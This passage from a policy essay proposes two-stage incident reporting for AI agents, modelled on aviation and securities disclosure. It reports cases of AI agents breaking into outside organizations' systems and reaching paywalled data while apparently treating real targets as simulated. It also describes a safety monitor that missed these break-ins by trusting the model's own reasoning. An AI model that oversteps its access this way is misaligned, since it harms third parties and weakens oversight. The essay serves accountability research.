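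Near-miss reports from this system can explain why people make mistakes far better than a crash form can. But NASA cannot estimate how common a problem is from voluntary reports, and the anonymous accounts put no pressure on any particular airline. It is also hard to prove how many accidents the system has prevented, because aviation improved in many other ways over the same decades.

Aviation keeps reports of near misses confidential and investigates accidents publicly. The same approach suits agents. An engineer who sees a filter stop an agent one step before it empties an account should be able to tell a neutral body without naming the employer. But once an agent has entered a third party's system, that party needs to know, and confidentiality mostly protects the developer.

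Pilots have a personal reason to report a confusing landing approach because they may have to fly it again, whereas an AI company's agents usually don't endanger its engineers. Pilots also know what they did, but an agent's near miss may exist only in a log that the company controls. A voluntary scheme for individuals could therefore add to a company's duty to report but could not replace it.

### Notice first, publication after the fix

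A rule could also require two reports on the same incident, with a short confidential notice to an authority at once and a public account after the repair. An early public report may show attackers a weakness they can still exploit, which is the main complaint about the SEC's four-day cyber deadline. Keeping the report permanently confidential would avoid that risk but put no pressure on the developer.

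| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer has reasonable grounds to believe the event occurred | 14 days after the fix, and no later than 90 days after the first notice |
| Readers | The authority and the people affected | Everyone |
| Contents | What the agent did, when, to whom, with which permissions, and whether it could happen again today | Cause, harm, number of people affected, what changed, and the three dates |
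| Left out | Any theory about the cause | Victims' names and details that would help an attacker |

Suppose the building firm complains on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its agent changed a supplier's bank details and paid a fraudster. The developer confirms this from its logs the same day, so its notice is due on Thursday, March 4. The authority may already have a similar notice about another company's agent, in which case it can warn both companies. The developer searches its records, finds 211 more cases and contacts those customers. On March 20 it releases an update that requires approval for any change of bank details. The developer's public account is due by April 3.

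Without the final 90-day limit, a developer could keep an incident secret by never finishing the repair. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days before publishing a flaw. If this developer had no fix by June 2, it would have to publish at least a warning and tell customers which setting to switch off. The authority could extend the limit if publication would put people in danger, but it should have to give a reason each time.

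The people affected should learn of the incident at the first stage, because they may be able to limit the damage. If an agent has taken a company's login details, the company can change them the same day. Philadelphia's police could have checked their tip records and ruled out a false lead. The developer may also be the only source of information for the people affected, as it was in both Anthropic cases.

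Disclosure is more complicated when the weakness is in another organization's system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the false tip and several other cases, withholds the other organizations' names at their request, to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, and gives less detail for the same reason. In one case, Anthropic's agents reached data that a website meant to charge for. Anthropic could stop its agents at once, but only the website's owner could close the gap. The deadline for public disclosure should therefore allow time for the victim's repairs as well as the developer's.

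It is less clear which authority should receive the first notice. No single regulator covers an agent that can send emails, pay bills and write software. The simplest system for developers would be one office that forwards each notice to the right agency, and existing law allows for this. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that California can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, but Congress has not yet created a federal standard. Until it does, a developer with customers in several states could have to report the same event on different forms and schedules.

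### Four objections

Critics of fast reporting say early reports are wrong, and Anthropic's accounts of break-ins by its models support them. In July the company described the incidents as closer to a failure in how it ran the tests than in the models, which had apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. The September account also mentioned deleted records, which the July account did not.

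But the basic facts of July, such as which models had entered how many organizations and when, needed much less correction than the explanation. A first notice that omits causes would avoid most of the error, provided that developers can correct honest mistakes without a penalty. However, it is hard to tell honest mistakes from self-serving ones. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty, but that depended on video that showed what had happened. With agents, officials would need the logs. At the second stage, a public account issued two weeks after a fix may still contain the wrong cause, because investigations can take longer than that. METR's independent investigation of the Claude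 break-ins was due to run for at least eight weeks.

A second complaint is that reporting punishes candid developers. Anthropic drew headlines about a murder case after searching its own records and publishing what it found, while a developer that never searched avoided such coverage. An AI safety group sued OpenAI after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A mandatory rule helps because rivals must report too, so readers can compare them. The securities evidence also suggests that concealment is risky, since share prices fell much further for cyberattacks that companies had withheld than for those they had announced. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. But both findings cover only listed companies and incidents that came to light. A private developer with poor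 logs may correctly expect that nobody will ever find out what happened, and a duty to report does little about that unless developers must also look for incidents.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating incidents, as it already does after data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often restrict what forensic investigators write down so that their findings cannot be used against the company in court. This leaves less information for the people trying to prevent the next breach. One answer, suggested by aviation practice, is to promise that a prompt and honest first notice will not lead to a fine for the event it describes and cannot be used as evidence in court. Anyone who sues could still obtain the logs.

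That promise is less valuable to an AI developer than to a pilot. The penalty pilots fear most comes from the FAA, so the FAA can waive it. A developer fears claims from its customers, its shareholders and the companies its agent broke into, and a regulator cannot waive those. A legislature could, but then the timber merchant could not recover its losses. Protecting the notice itself while still allowing lawsuits based on the underlying facts is a fair compromise, though some companies will probably still prefer not to know about their agents' incidents.

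Incident counts reflect detection as much as danger, and a fix cannot fully answer that objection. Anthropic's total rose from three break-ins to four because it searched more records, although its agents had done nothing new. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. A developer that had searched only a thousand records might have reported zero and looked safer.

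Developers can reduce the problem by publishing how much they searched and how good their searches are. An assessor could plant 100 artificial violations in the logs and see how many the developer's monitoring finds. If it finds 60, along with 30 real incidents in the same period, the true number of incidents is perhaps 50. This estimate assumes real incidents are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be badly wrong. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on records of break-ins by its models, the monitor missed the worst of them because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated and nobody was being harmed.
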